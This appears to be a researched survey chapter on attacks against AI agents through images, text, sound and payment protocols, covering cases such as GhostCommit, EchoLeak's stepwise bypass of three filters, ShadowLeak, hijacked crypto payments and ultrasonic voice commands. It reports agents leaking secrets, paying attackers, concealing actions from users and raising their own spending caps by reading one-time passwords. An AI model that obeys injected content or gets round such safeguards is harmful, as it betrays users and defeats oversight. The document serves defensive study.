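Coding agents are attractive targets because they can read passwords and change software. They also work with files from strangers. On sites such as GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which the project's developers review before accepting.

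In July 2026, the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated an attack called GhostCommit. *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (Malwarebytes, 2026) describes a pull request containing a harmless-looking PNG image and a change to AGENTS.md, a text file that tells coding agents how to work on the project. The changed file tells the agent to follow the image, which contains the harmful instructions. A human reviewer would probably read the text but not open the image.

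The attack takes effect later, when a developer asks the agent to do an ordinary task. The agent opens the image, reads the project's secrets file, and writes the contents into the source code as a list of integers. Each integer is the standard numeric code for one character, so "key" becomes 107, 101, 121. A scanner looking for passwords may not recognise the list, and the developer could mistake it for ordinary data. Anyone who can read the finished code can easily turn the numbers back into text. The agent never has to contact an unfamiliar server, because the secrets leave in the code it was asked to write.

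The researchers found that the runtime mattered more than the model. The coding tools Cursor and Antigravity both leaked the secrets when running Claude Sonnet. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same instructions but refused, replying that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code also refused with every other model the team tried. The runtime controls which files the model reads and what standing instructions it receives, so a success rate measured on a model alone may poorly predict the rate for a product built on it.

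Claude Code can still be misled by text in pictures, and it often accepted false content from images in the MemHarmBench tests. GhostCommit, however, depends on both an image and a text file that the agent normally treats as the project's own instructions. The attacker controls that file, much as the attacker in the OpenClaw test controlled the message sent with the picture. Malwarebytes advises development teams to restrict agents' access to secrets, inspect attachments that aren't text, and watch for unusual attempts to read passwords.

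The security vendor DeepKeep announced a similar attack, called InkJect, in 2026. IT-Online reports that the attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository, and a developer then asks a model to build something using that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page for a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use, and gave the developer no sign of the addition. The attacker took no private data during the test, but gained full administrative control of the website and could have come back for data later.

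DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are vulnerable, and that it disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. The team hid some of the text by making it white on a white background. In other images, it skewed the text or distorted its perspective, so that text-recognition scanners missed it but the models could still read it.

The announcement is weaker evidence than the other image demonstrations. DeepKeep says success rates varied between models but doesn't give them, so we can't tell whether the attack usually works or succeeded after many failures. DeepKeep also sells the specialised AI security that it argues companies need. Its technology chief claims that some models would refuse an instruction in text but follow it in an image. That may be true of particular prompts, but MemHarmBench found little difference between text and images.

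### Ways for data to leave

The demonstrations show that attackers can receive private data from agents in several ways, many of which don't look like sending data.

| Way out | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched image link | Writes a link with private data in the address, which the browser opens to display a picture | Le Chat, EchoLeak |
| Tool argument | Puts the data into a call, such as the body of an email or an address to visit | Gemini CLI, Comet |
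| Form field | Types the data into a form on a website | EIA, one of the attacks that the WebMirage team reran |
| Written file or record | Saves the data somewhere the attacker can read it | Gemini's calendar events, GitHub comments |
| Encoded output | Writes the data as numbers or in another code, then sends or saves it | GhostCommit |

Encoding usually disguises data that leaves by one of the other routes. A product may have several routes open at once. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a browser, a command shell and markdown images as ways to get secrets out of Devin, a coding agent.

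### The image link in Le Chat

The clearest example of a leak through an image link is the text-prompt attack on Mistral's Le Chat by Fu and colleagues, who also measured how much data it stole. In their scenario, a job applicant finds a prompt online that looks like gibberish but supposedly improves cover letters, and she pastes it into Le Chat with her letter. The model then writes an image link containing her name, phone number, city and email address. When her browser opens the link, the attacker's server receives these details along with her IP address, which any web server would receive.

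The researchers tried the prompt on 25 real conversations about job, visa and similar applications, in which they had replaced redacted personal details with fake ones. Le Chat wrote a working link every time. On average, 70.4% of the items in the link were personal details, and the link included 41.2% of the personal details in the conversation. The conversations contained an average of 7.4 such details, so the attacker would have received about three from each.

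A plain English version of the same instruction produced a working link only 44% of the time, but those links contained slightly more of the user's details (48.2%) than the optimised prompt's. Over all attempts, the optimised prompt extracted about twice as much because it produced the correct syntax every time, not because it was better at finding private information.

Fu and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and four days later stopped Le Chat from displaying external images. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. It blocked the route by which data left but did not make the model better at recognising malicious prompts. It would also have stopped an attack that used a malicious image to make the model produce the same link.

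### EchoLeak: past three filters

Microsoft 365 Copilot had more protection than Le Chat, but researchers at Aim Security still found a way to leak data through an image link. The attack, called EchoLeak, began with an ordinary text email to someone whose company used Copilot. Later, the employee would ask Copilot a question, and Copilot would retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the researchers got past each safeguard:

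1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections. The researchers worded the email as a normal business request to its human reader, and the classifier didn't flag it.
2. Copilot removed ordinary markdown links to outside websites from its answers. The researchers used a less common form of markdown, which puts the address on a separate line, and the filter missed it.
3. The browser refused to load pictures from websites that weren't on an approved list. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on the list that would fetch other web pages on request, and used it to pass the data to their own server.

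The email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would see at most what looked like a broken picture. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, but they do have to use Copilot.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for it, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores reflect how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage it could do, not how many people it has affected.

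Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak from a production AI system. That claim is doubtful, because the Le Chat demonstration came several months earlier. EchoLeak matters more as evidence that several filters can fail in turn, even at a company that had anticipated this kind of attack.

### Leaks through tools and shared records

Blocking image links helps, but a model with tools has other ways to send data. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Google had restricted markdown images and links in Gemini's replies, so the researchers found a way to make Gemini send private data through one of its tools instead. Their injections used text. Google has since fixed all three flaws that Tenable found.

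An attacker may be able to steal data without a message or a web request. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, January 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at the company Miggo Security hid instructions in the text of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it summarised their private meetings, saved the summary in a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could read the new event. Google has fixed this flaw as well.

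Coding agents can leak data through comments in the same way. *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* (Techzine, 2026) reports that Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University attacked three agents using text. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review posted secret keys in a pull request comment, disguised as review findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action also posted a key publicly. GitHub's Copilot agent had a scanner to catch secrets and a firewall to block suspicious connections, but it encoded the keys in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text, and saved them to the project through a permitted channel.

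Anthropic gave its flaw a severity score of 9.4, Google paid a reward of $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 after first calling the problem a known architectural limitation. One Claude-based coding product refused to copy out secrets in the GhostCommit attack, but Anthropic's review tool, also based on Claude, posted secrets publicly because it placed the title of a stranger's pull request in its system prompt.

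### Leaks that users and companies can't see

Some leaks leave almost no evidence on the victim's side. ShadowLeak attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with hidden text in an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that Deep Research could read the user's Gmail and browse the web, so the hidden text instructed it to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so it might never appear in the user's browser or in their employer's records of activity on company devices. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

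*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a leak would escape notice if someone checked only the agent's final answer. The researchers built an agent around Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and put a secret key in its prompt. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the software automatically added the page's title, description and other text to the prompt. That text included an instruction to send the key to the attacker.

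The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 attack runs (88%). These attacks used text, not images. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was harmless. It did not contact the server in any of the 120 runs with ordinary pages.

In half the runs, the instruction told the agent to split the key into four pieces and send each one separately, to get past software that looks for complete secrets. Splitting lowered the share of runs in which the agent contacted the attacker from 99% to 77%. The researchers also report that it lowered the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request from 96.7% to 26.3%, but they give a figure of only 15.8% for the first three requests combined. That is impossible under their own definition, since those three include the first, so the result for splitting is hard to interpret.

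The overall rate probably overstates the risk to commercial products because the secret was already in the prompt, the system prompt gave only the tool format, and the model was small. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, commercial models seldom followed plain instructions written on an image.

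The researchers then compared several defences, with 30 runs for each. A warning in the system prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. Using both reduced it to 57%. A list of approved websites blocked every leak, because the software checked each request after the model made it and didn't rely on the model to recognise the attack.

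Such a list protects data only if the sites on it are safe. Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker could pass data through a legitimate site that redirects visitors elsewhere or has been compromised. EchoLeak sent data out in a similar way, through a Microsoft address that the company had approved.

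## Financial harm: attacks found on the web, payment tests and usage bills

A hijacked agent can cost its user money by making a payment or placing an order the user never wanted, or by buying an attacker's product when the user asked for something similar. It can also run up a computing bill by generating too much text or calling tools too often.

People have planted payment instructions on live websites, and a text attack in 2026 led to a large theft of cryptocurrency. The evidence that images can steer purchases or inflate bills comes from experiments.

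### Payment instructions on live websites

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages, to find out whether anyone uses prompt injection outside the laboratory. Software first scanned the pages for typical phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Google then used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most early matches were harmless, because security researchers quote the same phrases when they write about these attacks.

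Many of the real injections were pranks, advertising or attempts to keep AI tools away from a site. A small number tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the underlying counts, the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers had already published. The archive leaves out most social media.

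Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Two were meant to obtain money. One, in an HTML comment, set out a complete PayPal transaction, with a link, a $5,000 amount and confirmation steps. The other used the page's metadata to send agents to a Stripe payment link for a donation.

Sewani thinks the detail in the PayPal instruction suggests that its author meant it for immediate use. But a prankster could also have written it, and other pages in the collection asked for a poem about corn or tried to fill summaries with the word "cows". Sewani doesn't report a completed payment in either case.

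The clearest evidence of an attempt to make money comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026. A website posed as documentation for a Python library, and hidden text told agents they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The site accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and generated a fake key after an ether payment. Human visitors also saw the payment options. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website.

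The company then built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and broad freedom to choose its tools, so a more restricted product might do better.

The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, so there could still have been victims. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. The attacker would need 1,667 payments of $3 to collect as much as the single PayPal instruction requested.

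All of these injections were text. Google and Forcepoint found their examples by searching for phrases, so they would have missed the same words inside a picture. We can learn very little from their results about how often attackers use images.

### A theft through a public post

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The case also involved Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the case as an incident with realised harm.

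Bankr, the service behind the agent, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that whoever controls the account also controls the wallet. Before the theft, Grok's wallet held a digital membership token that appears to have expanded its power to make transfers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, and the two AI systems transferred 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB.

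Bankr says about 80% of the funds came back and the rest remains in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. If the tokens were worth $150,000, about $30,000 is in dispute.

This was a text attack, but it shows that an injection can cause a real loss without a stolen key.

### Pictures that steer a purchase

If a user has already asked an agent to buy something, a dishonest seller may only need to influence the agent's choice, not trigger the purchase. WebMirage's product pictures influenced agents' choices in browser tests.

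Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested whether a picture could do this even when the user asked for the cheapest item. Each of their 200 scenarios, modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, contained one cheap product and one expensive one. They altered the expensive product's picture by at most 8/255 per colour value to minimise

L<sub>action</sub> + λL<sub>dec</sub>

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to click on the expensive product. The second, weighted by λ, falls as the model's internal representation of the picture moves away from the original and towards the average for 500 cheap items. The aim is to weaken the connection between the product's appearance and the high price printed beside it.

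The table shows how often each model chose the expensive product. The researchers had full access to the model behind Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent that operates phone apps. For the other three, they relied on attacks transferring from two open models.

| Model or agent | Unaltered page | "Best deal" label | Pop-up | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 4% | 32% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 19% | 22% | 41% |
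| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 15% | 20% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 13% | 18% | 35% |

In 45% of the successful attacks that Qian and Kang inspected, the agent mentioned the high price but justified the choice anyway, for example by calling a $499 product better value. In another 30%, it ignored the price. In the remaining 25%, it mistook a neighbouring item's price for the product's.

The transfer rates are much higher than those for exact tool calls, probably because the model only had to click on one of two products. The test was also easier for the attacker than a real shop would be. The attacker knew the page layout, the model made one choice from a screenshot, and no purchase followed. All three commercial models are now old.

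Newer models can still misread a product picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed image perturbations on public versions of CLIP and tried them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In one example, a user asked which of three luxury watches to buy, and the assistant recommended the middle one because it looked more premium. This example shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it works, because the study's success rates of 22% to 100% are for misidentifying people and getting past content filters.

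If the user sets a price limit, ordinary software can reject any product that exceeds it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to catch. In its simulated shop, which shows five products from the requested category without prices, an altered picture makes a computer-use agent favour one of them. All five are legitimate choices, so the agent breaks no rule by picking the attacker's product.

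### How signed payment mandates work

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make agents safe enough to handle money. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and is designed to limit what agents can do.

It does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how they work in version 0.2 when the user is present:

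1. The agent contacts a merchant and fills a cart.
2. The merchant signs the finished checkout.
3. The agent asks the user's wallet provider for payment options and selects one.
4. The agent drafts both mandates. A separate program that doesn't use a language model, called the Trusted Surface, shows them to the user and asks for approval.
5. The wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
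6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment.

Both mandates contain the same digest, a short code computed from the signed checkout:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

In practice, the function H gives a different code if anything in the checkout changes. If someone raises the price after the user has approved it, the codes no longer match and the payment fails.

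A user who wants to leave the agent working alone signs open mandates in advance. These contain limits instead of a finished cart. Eco, in a vendor's summary of the specification, lists the main ones: permitted merchants and items, a budget, permitted payees and payment methods, an amount range and a date range. The agent later signs closed mandates for a particular purchase with its own key. The wallet provider and merchant should accept them only if they satisfy conditions such as

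minimum ≤ amount ≤ maximum, and payee ∈ permitted payees

These checks are arithmetic and list lookups, so an image can't override them, though it could still influence the agent before they run.

| Stage | What the protocol can check | What an injected image might still change |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the limits | That the user approved them | The proposed maximum or list of payees, if the user doesn't notice |
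| Looking up payment methods | Nothing, because there is no cart or mandate for it yet | Whose payment methods the agent requests |
| Choosing a product | That the purchase is within the limits | Which permitted product the agent buys |
| Paying after approval | That the details match the signed checkout | Nothing, unless the attacker also gets a signing key or finds a software flaw |

The third column is an inference from text attacks, since the AP2 tests described below didn't use images. But a product photo can reach the agent at the same stage as a product description, and MemHarmBench found that a recent model accepted false content almost as often from images as from text.

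### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent based on AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they put an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly conflicted with what the user wanted. They tested only one task on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a high ranking does not necessarily lead to a purchase.

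A larger study followed in September 2026. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran Google's sample code for AP2 with the inexpensive Flash-Lite models and tried three kinds of attack through product descriptions.

| What the merchant's text did | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | The wallet returned the other customer's details | 90% |
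| Told the agent to change the cart | A signed cart with an unlisted item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% |
| Claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued and a more expensive one had replaced it | The agent recommended the more expensive product | 73.3% |

In the lookup attack, the wallet returned a label such as a card's brand and last four digits, which isn't enough to make a payment. The researchers had also refined the wording over several rounds, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker.

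The false claim about stock is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction for the model to refuse. The agent draws a sensible conclusion from bad information. This attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies, so training can probably help. But newer models aren't necessarily safer. The 73.3% rate is for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the rate for its predecessor was 23.3%.

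The sample agent in these tests had no limits in its mandates. Another of Google's sample agents sets permitted payees and an amount range, which would block some changes to the cart. A budget would also cap the loss from a false stock claim, but the agent could still choose the more expensive of two products if both were within the budget.

Louck and colleagues propose comparing the signed cart with the original listing, and tying each wallet lookup to the logged-in user so that the agent can't specify someone else. In their tests, these measures blocked the first two attacks without rejecting legitimate purchases. The third attack leaves the cart consistent, so they would have the agent ask the user before it picks the more expensive of two matching products.

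Aviv and colleagues show how a merchant can lead an agent to set the wrong limits. In their example, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and plans to let the agent buy it unattended. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may require authorisation for up to $80. The merchant's quote tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee, so the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.

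A second AI agent should detect the difference, but a software update has made it less strict. The Trusted Surface shows the user the $80 maximum, and the user approves it because there has been no warning. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, 60% more than the user's limit, and every signature is valid.

This attack works only if the merchant is dishonest, the check is weakened and the user is inattentive. A picture could contain the false claim about the $80, but the merchant would still need to control the quote tool.

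### Spending caps that the agent can raise

A spending cap offers little protection if the agent can change it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models that could read one-time passwords in the user's email, and nine bypassed the user's policies to lift the cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

A one-time password normally shows that the account holder approves a change. An agent that can read the mailbox can supply that proof itself, whether the malicious instruction arrives as text or in a picture. The cap is effective only if a separate system controls it and the agent can't access the code that changes it.

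### Who pays for an unauthorised purchase

Payment laws usually protect people from transactions they didn't authorise. With an agent, the user did authorise something, but it may be unclear whether that authorisation covers what the agent did after reading a malicious instruction.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If the consumer gave someone the card or login details, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting them.

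A bank could therefore argue that a user who gave an agent access to an account accepted the risk. The user could reply that permission to buy a guitar doesn't include permission to pay a thief. The rule refers to a "person", and it isn't obvious how that applies to software acting for the user.

Credit cards have stronger protection, because federal law limits the holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But this limit also applies only if whoever used the card had no actual or apparent authority to do so. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, says that banks hold customers who authorise an AI to act responsible for what it does. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

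The European Union's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The payment provider must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, with exceptions for cases such as fraud or gross negligence by the customer. A record that the customer's card or login was used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The directive doesn't settle whether a customer's general permission for an agent to make payments covers a payment that an attacker caused.

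The same question arises under the United Kingdom's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which came from the same directive. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026, considers a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that changes the bank details, and the agent pays it. Because the business had consented in advance to automatic payments, the bank may say that the business authorised this one. The business would have a stronger case for a refund if it had allowed the agent to pay only existing suppliers at verified accounts.

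Since October 2024, the UK has also required banks to reimburse many victims who were tricked into authorising a transfer. The definition of this fraud refers to a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer. In the invoice example, the fraudster deceived only the software, and the rules don't make clear whether that counts.

Money spent on a purchase that an attacker steered is even harder to recover under these rules. The user asked for a guitar and received one, so the payment was probably authorised and the user got some benefit from it. The practical remedy is probably to return the item or complain about a misleading listing.

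Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that AP2's signed records could help settle some disputes by showing what information each participant received. According to its headline, the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. A record could even count against the user. In the camera example, it would show a valid approval for up to $80, but not the original $50 limit unless someone had kept the conversation.

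### Pictures that run up a bill

An attacker can also cost someone money without using a payment tool. AI companies usually charge developers for each token a model reads or writes, so an image that makes the model write a very long reply raises the bill. The developer pays if the model runs in their product, while a subscriber may instead use up their usage allowance.

The early example is Verbose Images, an attack that Gao, Bai and colleagues published in 2024. A model normally stops when it writes a special end token. Their software altered a picture to make that token less likely at every position, partly by minimising

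L<sub>end</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> P(end token at position i | picture, earlier tokens)

where N is the length of the reply. Two further terms made the model less certain about each word and its internal states more varied, which also encouraged it to continue. On small open-weight models, the altered pictures made replies about eight times as long on average. The VMA attack of 2025 went further and got open-weight models to write 10,000 tokens.

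Prices vary by model, but suppose a commercial service pays $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Reading an image costs less than one cent at Claude's standard limit of 1,568 tokens per image, however large the original file. A normal 200-token answer costs half a cent, while a 10,000-token answer costs 25 cents. A service that processed 100,000 malicious images a day would pay $25,000 a day for the long answers, instead of $500 for normal ones.

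Repeated tool calls can cost more, because the runtime sends the whole conversation back to the model after each one. If the first input has C tokens and each round adds d more, the total input after n model calls is

nC + d × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per round. At $5 per million input tokens, a task with five model calls uses 70,000 input tokens and costs 35 cents. If an injected instruction keeps the agent going for 50 calls, it uses 2.95 million input tokens and costs $14.75, which is 42 times as much for ten times as many calls. Some providers charge less for repeated input, which would reduce the difference, while any paid tools would increase it.

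One site in Google's survey tried a similar attack with text, directing AI tools to a page that streamed endless text, apparently to waste their resources or make them time out. Google didn't report that anyone received a large bill as a result.

The image results come from open-weight models that the researchers had full access to, so the dollar figures above apply only if a similar attack works on a paid model. Developers can also cap the length of a reply, the number of calls and the total cost of a task. With a limit of 1,000 output tokens, the picture that would have cost 25 cents costs at most 2.5 cents, although the user may get an incomplete answer.

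## Attacks through sound, video and physical scenes

Attackers can alter a sound recording to trigger a tool call, just as they can alter an image's pixels. They can also speak an instruction aloud or print it on a sign. In experiments with sound, several models have written tool calls that only the attacker wanted, and a commercial smartphone texted its user's live location to the attacker. In tests so far, attacks using video, printed signs and medical scans have changed models' answers or decisions but have not triggered tool calls.

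### How sound reaches a model

In many voice assistants, one program transcribes speech, a language model reads the transcript, and a third program may read the answer aloud. Newer models take in sound directly. Some cut the recording into short slices and match each one to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which gives a sequence of audio tokens. Others convert measurements of the sound into the same numerical form they use for text.

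To attack a pipeline that transcribes speech, the attacker has to get words into the transcript, but a person hearing the audio may not recognise them as words. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes distorted recordings that sounded like noise to people but were still transcribed correctly by speech services. A filter can check the transcript, but if the transcript doesn't record who spoke, a stranger's words can look like the user's.

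A model that processes sound directly may keep more information about the speaker, but it doesn't have to produce a transcript that anyone can check. An optimised sound that contains no words can also change the model's output, just as a perturbed image can.

### The first experiments

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) attacked two open-weight models, LLaVA with images and PandaGPT with images and sounds. Adding a written or spoken instruction didn't work on either model, so they used the models' weights to optimise perturbations to the images and sounds.

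When asked to describe the sound in one altered recording, PandaGPT replied with a phishing message. In a second type of attack, the model's first reply included a statement that it would follow a certain instruction. Because that reply stayed in the conversation, the model then followed the instruction. One recording made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy.

These were proofs of concept on weak models. The researchers set no limit on how much they changed the images and sounds, and in the second attack the user could see the instruction in the model's first reply. Neither model had tools, so the attacks could change only the models' answers.

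### Audio files that trigger tools

By 2025, researchers were targeting commands that would matter to a voice assistant. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used the weights of Qwen2-Audio to compute two- and four-second bursts of noise that made the model write a wake phrase, alone or followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. The bursts worked every time, even when limited to 1% of full amplitude. However, the noise was the model's only input, with no user request to compete with it, and no tool was connected. The team also trained the bursts with random time shifts and background noise to help them survive being played through a loudspeaker, and reports that the attack works through the air.

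Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested actual tool calls in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. In their attack, AudioHijack, the user gives an assistant a recording from someone else, such as a meeting or a piece of music. The attacker can change the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask.

The method resembles the white-box attacks on images. The software optimises a 15-second recording over 100 sample requests and rewards the model's attention to the audio. Codebooks make this harder because choosing the nearest entry is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so during training the software calculates gradients as if the model had used a weighted mixture of entries.

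Adding noise to a recording can produce an audible hiss. AudioHijack instead gives each short frame x<sub>k</sub> its own artificial echo δ<sub>k</sub>:

altered frame = x<sub>k</sub> ∗ δ<sub>k</sub>

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds together delayed and scaled copies of the sound, much as a room does. The team calls the result imperceptible, but its experiments included no human listeners. For its sound-quality scores, the team also compared the altered recording with a version that already has an ordinary echo, so the scores don't measure how noticeable the echo itself is.

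Three of the 13 open-weight models could use tools. The table shows how often each made the right call with the right arguments on 100 requests not used in training.

| Attacker's goal | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for a chosen phrase | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Download a chosen file | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Read the user's calendar and email it out | 95% | 83% | 59% |

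Voxtral-Mini did worst on the last goal because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The researchers then sent recordings that had worked on their own machines to three models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. The tool attacks succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini and 41% on its larger Voxtral Small. These rates are far higher than those for perturbed images on leading commercial models. However, two of the targets were hosted versions of the models used to make the recordings, and the third shared its audio encoder with one of those models. The researchers also defined the tools themselves and sent the recordings as files, so they didn't test a finished product or a sound played in a room.

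Outside the laboratory, a recording is usually compressed before a model receives it. Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to hear, often including the perturbation. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) got around this by altering the compact representation inside a neural audio codec, a program that compresses sound, and training the attack against many levels of compression. With full access to the target models, they produced the attacker's chosen text 85.5% of the time after compression with Opus, a common format for internet calls. Altering the sound wave directly never worked more than 26% of the time, even with the same training.

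In one scenario, a bank's voice agent approves a transfer, but the test checked only what the agent said. The attacker is also the caller, so the victim is the bank, not a user. The sound never travelled through the air.

### Commands played aloud

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a stranger plays a command over the user's voice as the user talks to an assistant. The attacker has only black-box access. The command begins with words that sound like a system update. The researchers disguised it in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion, unusual speed and a foreign language.

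Ultrasound works because microphones don't respond perfectly evenly. The attacker uses the speech x(t) to vary the strength of a tone above 20 kHz, which people can't hear:

s(t) = [1 + m·x(t)] · cos(2πf<sub>c</sub>t)

Here f<sub>c</sub> is the tone's frequency and m controls how strongly the speech changes it. A microphone's output includes a small amount of s(t)², and squaring the signal gives

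s(t)² = ½[1 + m·x(t)]² · [1 + cos(4πf<sub>c</sub>t)]

Multiplying out the first bracket gives a term m·x(t), which is the original speech at its ordinary pitch. The device therefore records a voice that nobody in the room heard. In 2017, researchers demonstrated this attack, called DolphinAttack, on older voice assistants.

In a simulated environment with more than 50 tools, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average across 11 models and 69% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Another AI model helped judge success from the responses and tool calls. On Gemini 3 Pro, the ultrasonic disguise succeeded 92% of the time, but whispering succeeded only 16% of the time. Gemini completed the user's own request 93% of the time without an attack but only 41% with one, so a user might well notice that something had gone wrong, even without hearing the command.

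The team then played the sounds through a speaker half a metre from a device. The average success rate was 69% with the speaker directly in front and 28% with it at a right angle. In a smaller test at distances of two to five metres, foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 cases.

Twenty volunteers used a Doubao AI smartphone without knowing when an attack would come. The ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time, and few people noticed them. Volunteers heard commands spoken in a dialect or foreign language more often, but didn't understand them. In a separate demonstration, the phone turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker. This is the strongest evidence that sound can start a harmful action on a real device, though it comes from only one phone, and the attacker used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker.

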